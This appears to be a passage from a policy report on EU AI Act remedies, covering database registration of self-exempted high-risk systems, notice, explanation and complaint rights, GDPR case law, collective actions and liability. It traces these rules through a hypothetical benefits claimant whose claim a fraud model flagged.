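In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing that registration as part of the AI Omnibus. Providers would still have documented their reasoning, but would no longer have entered the system in the database. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that industry largely welcomed the change, while civil society and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole. Sixty organisations and individuals objected to the proposal.

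The objection seems good to me. A regulator can request a provider's reasoning only if it knows that the system exists. Under the Act, market surveillance authorities must take the database into account when they check for wrong classifications. Without the entries, they would have to wait for a complaint, and a person affected by such a system may never learn about it.

The argument against requiring registration is that it can be disproportionate. If a tool only reformats CVs, it is fair to ask why its maker should file anything in a register of high-risk systems. But the makers who most need checking will also claim, as honest makers do, that their tools only perform minor tasks.

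Parliament and the Council kept the duty. In *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, the law firm Travers Smith described this as a reversal of the earlier drafts. In the recitals of the final law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), Parliament and the Council called registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they shortened the entry by deleting two of its nine items: the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available.

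The remaining information is the provider's contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition the provider relies on. A reader can therefore see that a company considers its benefits software "preparatory", but not its reasons, which only an authority can request.

Lawmakers defended the shorter form as cheaper and more proportionate. That is plausible for the country list, which a provider would have had to update whenever it entered a new market. But without the list, a Portuguese regulator can no longer use the entries to identify the self-exempted systems on sale in Portugal. Removing the summary of grounds probably saves almost nothing, since the provider still has to write the full reasoning and could have copied a paragraph from it.

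Police and migration systems can use the same exemption, but their entries go into the closed section. These entries are even shorter because they also omit the condition the supplier relied on. The regulator can see that a supplier has exempted its system, but must request the documentation to find out on what basis.

### When registration starts

The starting date for registration is not entirely clear. The AI Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, covering classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone the registration requirement in Article 49, which is in a different section of that chapter. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, pointed out that companies might therefore still have had to register by the old date of 2 August 2026.

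In practice, the registration duty can hardly work before 2 December 2027. The rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk and the option for a provider to exempt itself both apply only from that date. A provider can't sensibly declare that its system complies with requirements not yet in force, and a welfare office can't be expected to summarise an assessment it doesn't yet have to do. Lawmakers could have settled the matter by adding Article 49 to the list of postponed provisions.

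There is also nowhere to register yet. Henning reported in July 2026 that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027. The prototype website already has a welcome page and answers to common questions. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that self-exempted systems must be registered and that only public bodies need to register their uses.

If the Commission keeps to that schedule, providers and public bodies will have at most five months to use the database before the high-risk duties start. If it misses December 2027, providers will be unable to register new high-risk systems, and Article 26 will therefore bar public authorities from using them.

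## Explanation, complaint and collective redress

A benefits claimant needs more than the EU database to find out how a fraud model affected her claim and to get a wrong decision corrected. The coalition wrote its seven amendments of 2022 to meet that need.

### The seven amendments

Suppose that a city refuses a woman's claim for housing benefit after a fraud model has flagged it. The amendments, which EDRi published as a package that lawmakers should adopt together, would have changed her position as follows:

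1. A new title on the "rights of affected persons" would have put her rights in one part of the Act. It would have given her nothing to enforce by itself.
2. She would have had a right not to be subject to a system that breaks the Act. She could have relied on it if the Act banned the model outright, or if the supplier had skipped a required test.
3. The office would have had to tell her that it had used the model. She could also have requested further information, because the refusal affected her significantly.
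4. She could have complained to the national regulator if she thought the office had violated her rights under the Act.
5. An organisation could have represented her, and a public interest organisation could have complained itself.
6. She could have gone to court against the regulator.
7. She could have gone to court against the welfare office for infringing her rights.

The rights to complain, to have a representative and to go to court closely resemble those in the GDPR. The right not to be subject to an unlawful system was bolder, because it would have let people challenge a breach of the Act itself. But they might have used it to challenge sound decisions over minor breaches, such as a late form, unless courts limited it to breaches that affected them.

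### Parliament's votes in June 2023

The European Parliament's committees accepted two of these ideas. Their text let people get an explanation of decisions that involved high-risk systems and complain when a system violated their rights. The full Parliament then kept both on 14 June 2023, but members voted down a right to explanation for all AI systems and a right for public interest organisations to complain, as Chander and her EDRi colleague Ella Jakubowska reported in Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023).

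The coalition's 2022 text limited requests for further information to people on whom a system had a significant impact. With that limit, a right to an explanation for all systems would have excluded most trivial cases, such as film recommendations, but it would have covered systems that providers declare low-risk. AlgoSoc points out that nobody has to explain those systems under the final Act, even if the provider's declaration is wrong.

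Chander regretted the vote on organisations more. In EDRi's statement, carried by EUbusiness (2023), she argued that their complaints would have helped to "fill accountability gaps", particularly for the most marginalised. A woman who depends on a welfare office may not want to report it, and she can't see from her own file a pattern that an advice centre can find across fifty similar refusals.

### Notice under Article 26

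The final text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires, in Article 26, that deployers using an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people tell those people that they are subject to its use. The welfare office therefore has to tell the claimant about the model even if an official made the final decision.

However, the article does not specify when or how the notice must be given. The office could probably comply by putting a sentence in the application form, which the claimant may have forgotten by the time the refusal arrives. In 2024 Iwańska and colleagues noted that the Commission planned no guidelines on this duty. The AI Omnibus has since added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, so the Commission could recommend repeating the notice in the refusal letter.

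People the police assess may never get a notice. The EU's data protection rules for law enforcement apply to them instead, and let member states restrict what these people are told.

### Explanation under Article 86

Once the claimant knows about the model, she can ask the office to explain the refusal. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she has this right if:

- the office took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
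- the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way; and
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

A refusal of housing benefit has legal effects, and the third condition depends on her own view, so she doesn't have to prove harm first. The first condition could be disputed, because the article only requires a decision "on the basis of" the output, while Recital 171, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page, describes a decision based "mainly" on it. If the model merely picked out her file and an official then spent a week investigating, the office could cite the recital and refuse to explain. The binding article favours the claimant, but a court may have to settle the point.

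If the right applies, the office must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It might tell her that the model flagged her claim, and that an official then checked her bank statements and found an undeclared payment. She could dispute the payment. It is less clear whether the office must also explain why the model flagged her, for example because she had moved house three times in a year. The office could argue that the reason for the flag is neither the system's role nor a main element of the decision.

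Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply. It also gives her no right to a new decision, so the office can fully explain a bad refusal and still leave it in place. Member states can restrict the right by law, and Iwańska and colleagues expect them to do so mostly for police and migration authorities. A welfare ministry might also want an exception, arguing that explaining a fraud model helps people cheat.

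The legal article *The Right to Explanation* (2025) treats Article 86 as innovative but structurally weak, particularly on enforcement. The Act's list of breaches with set maximum fines supports this criticism, because it includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but omits the duty to explain. Member states can still penalise a refusal to explain under their general power to punish any infringement. AlgoSoc sees more practical value in the right because a claimant can use it without starting legal proceedings.

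### What data protection law adds

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the claimant's position also depends on the GDPR. The EU Court of Justice has widened the GDPR right in two cases about credit scoring.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a woman whose loan application had failed asked the credit agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that banks took the decisions. The Court rejected this argument in 2023 and ruled that an automated score can itself count as a decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant the information she needed, and the bank would not normally have it.

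*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but showing her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

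| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the system | Takes the decision, or produces a score that largely determines it | Produces output on which the deployer bases the decision |
| Data | Personal data only | Any data |
| Systems | Any automated processing | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Explanation | How the system used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
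| Further rights | Human intervention, and a right to contest the decision | None |

The GDPR right is stronger where it applies. If officials almost always refuse the claims that the model flags, the claimant can probably rely on *SCHUFA* and ask for both an explanation of the flag and a human review. If they investigate properly, she will probably have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. She can't know which applies until the office explains the model's role, so she could sensibly invoke both laws in the same letter.

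AlgoSoc concluded in April 2024 that Article 86 might add little in practice, given the overlap, but could still be useful for partly automated decisions on public services and benefits. The 2025 ruling strengthens the argument that Article 86 might add little. It may also make the article more useful for those partly automated decisions, because a national court interpreting "clear and meaningful" could follow the Court in rejecting unintelligible formulas.

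### Complaints under Article 85

The claimant can also complain to the market surveillance authority. In its April 2024 review, published by Amnesty International, the coalition welcomed this right but objected that the Act did not let public interest organisations complain or represent individuals.

The objection about complaints was wrong. Article 85, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page, lets "any natural or legal person" complain if they have grounds to consider that somebody has infringed the Act, and an association is a legal person. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded*, also emphasises that both kinds of person can complain, and ECNL's staff had read the article the same way by August 2024. The final text therefore allows what Parliament had voted down a year earlier. An advice centre could report the welfare office in its own name and keep its clients' names out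 of the complaint.

The coalition was right about representation, since the Act has no rule allowing the claimant to appoint an organisation to exercise her rights. It also had good reason to complain that the procedure "lacks teeth". The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. But in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, point out that the authority has no duty to investigate or even respond, and that the Act provides for no judicial scrutiny of what it does.

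An Article 85 complaint is closer to a tip-off than to a legal claim. An authority that acts on it can demand documents, order changes or have the system withdrawn, which may protect thousands of later claimants, but it cannot award this claimant her housing benefit. She has to appeal against the refusal under national law, and she should not wait for the authority, because the time limit may run out first.

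An equality body may be more useful to her than the market surveillance authority if she suspects discrimination. Under Article 77, bodies that enforce fundamental rights law can obtain documentation that the Act requires. The Omnibus routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the provider or deployer. The equality body therefore depends on how quickly another regulator acts, but it could obtain technical evidence that the claimant would struggle to get herself.

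### Collective actions

Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws covered by the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020. Under that directive, member states designate "qualified entities", typically consumer organisations, which can sue a trader on behalf of many consumers. These entities can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice and to order redress, such as compensation or a refund.

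This would suit a group of borrowers whom a bank had scored with an unlawful system. It would probably not help the housing benefit claimant, because the directive protects consumers dealing with traders, and a city deciding on benefits is not acting as a trader. The same applies to people under police surveillance and asylum seekers. Job applicants are not normally acting as consumers either. Iwańska and colleagues therefore expect the route to work mostly for credit scoring, insurance premiums and generative AI in the private sector.

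The cost may deter organisations from suing even on behalf of consumers. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier describe representative actions as expensive and hard to fund, and the directive leaves each member state to decide how to reduce the costs.

The GDPR offers the welfare claimant a better collective route. She can authorise a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain or sue for her, including against a public authority. It can claim compensation for her only if national law allows this. But the organisation would have to show that personal data was misused, and a breach of the AI Act does not always involve such misuse.

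### Compensation

Suppose the claimant wins her appeal after eight months, but has meanwhile lost her flat. The AI Act gives her no right to damages. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to deal with damages, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, lawmakers had justified the AI Act's limited remedies partly by pointing to that proposal. The directive would have let people ask for evidence before they sued, to find out whether they had a case.

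The remaining EU measure is the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the other side to disclose evidence. But she has to sue first, and Lazaro Cabrera and Maier fear that people will therefore decide not to sue, or will settle without knowing what happened.

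The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not impose liability for financial loss alone, discrimination or breaches of privacy, which are the most likely harms from a fraud model, a hiring tool or a credit score. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, while the claimant may be complaining about how the welfare office used a model that worked as designed. To recover eight months of lost benefit and the costs of losing her flat, she would have to rely on national rules on public authorities' liability, or on the GDPR if the office misused her data.

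### Existing courts and regulators

The European Commission's *Recital 170* page reproduces lawmakers' reason for stopping here, which is that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. The welfare case partly supports this, because an administrative court can overturn the refusal and an AI regulator cannot. The court also doesn't need to understand the model to see that the claimant had declared all her income.

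De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, describe what EU law already guarantees in the fields it governs. Authorities must take care over their decisions, hear the person affected, give access to the file and state their reasons, even if the specific law does not mention these duties. The reasons should let that person judge whether going to court is worthwhile. They also warn that the EU's growing number of digital remedies is fragmented and confusing. Seven more rights would not necessarily have made the system clearer, although they call for better coordination, not for fewer remedies.

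Lazaro Cabrera and Maier call the assumption behind the recital misguided. Several companies may share responsibility for one system, which makes it hard to know whom to sue. Equality law can shift the burden of proof, but the claimant first has to produce some evidence from an opaque system. Litigation also puts the cost and risk on individuals, even when the fault affects everyone the system assesses. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier want stronger collective actions and a reversed burden of proof in cases involving AI.

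Both sides have a point, because they are largely talking about different problems. Existing courts are reasonably good at correcting one refusal for a claimant who appeals, but much worse at finding a fault in a model that produced a thousand refusals, most of them unchallenged. A regulator could find such a fault, so the missing duty to investigate complaints is a more serious gap than the lack of another route to court.

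### Complaint channels in 2026

The European Commission's AI Office now takes complaints through an online form. According to the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, the form covers only systems under the office's exclusive competence. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. Complainants can write in any official EU language, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains that they cannot remain anonymous. The Omnibus allows the office to use its investigative powers after a complaint but does not require it to.

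A complaint about a city's fraud model will normally belong with a national authority rather than the AI Office. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office may refer complaints to these authorities, but some countries were not ready to receive them. Member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities. A year later, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), listed only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having fully notified the Commission of their central contact points. Three others had done so provisionally.

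A country on that list may still lack a good procedure. Sacchetto and Carrer, in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, studied Italy for two campaign groups, the Hermes Center and The Good Lobby Italia. They found that Article 85 leaves the procedure to member states, and that the provisions in Italy's draft AI law were "embryonic and vague". Italy had also missed the November 2024 deadline for naming the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77. They wrote their legal analysis before anyone could test the system with real complaints about high-risk uses.

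After a workshop with Italian digital rights groups in October 2025, Sacchetto and Carrer proposed a procedure for the National Cybersecurity Agency, which handles complaints in Italy. The agency would register a complaint within 5 to 10 days, decide within 30 days whether it was admissible, and rule or take provisional measures within 60 days. If the agency did not respond, the complainant could turn to an internal transparency officer and, after another 15 days, to the administrative courts. An authority that received a complaint by mistake would have to forward it within five working days. The agency would also publish anonymised records of closed cases so that other claimants could learn from them.

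This would give Italians much of what the coalition's sixth amendment would have given everyone in the EU. A member state can adopt such rules without changing the AI Act, because Article 85 leaves the procedure to national authorities. But a claimant's chance of getting an answer will then depend on which country she lives in.

### When the rights apply

Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Articles 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus kept the general starting date for them (amended text on Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* page). The duty to notify people under Article 26 does not start until 2 December 2027.

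The claimant could already file a complaint against the office if she thought its model amounted to social scoring, which the Act bans. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A claimant could argue that it already applies to her because Annex III lists the system, but the office would have a strong reply, since the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. If the city bought its fraud model before then and leaves the design unchanged, she may have to wait until August 2030 for her explanation. Austria's social ministry has nevertheless commissioned a consumer manual on the right, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center.
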